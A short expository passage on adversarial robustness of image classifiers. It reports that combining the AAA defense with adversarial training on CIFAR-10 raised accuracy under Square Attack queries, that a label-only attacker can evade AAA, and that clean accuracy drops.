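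Defenders can make an attack harder to carry out and also make the model more robust. Chen and colleagues added AAA to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which raised its accuracy after 2,500 Square Attack queries from 67.4% to 80.1%. An attacker who switched to using only the predicted labels would get around AAA but would still face the adversarially trained boundary. The drawback is lower accuracy on clean images, 87.0% compared with 94.8%, which AAA's designers had hoped to avoid.
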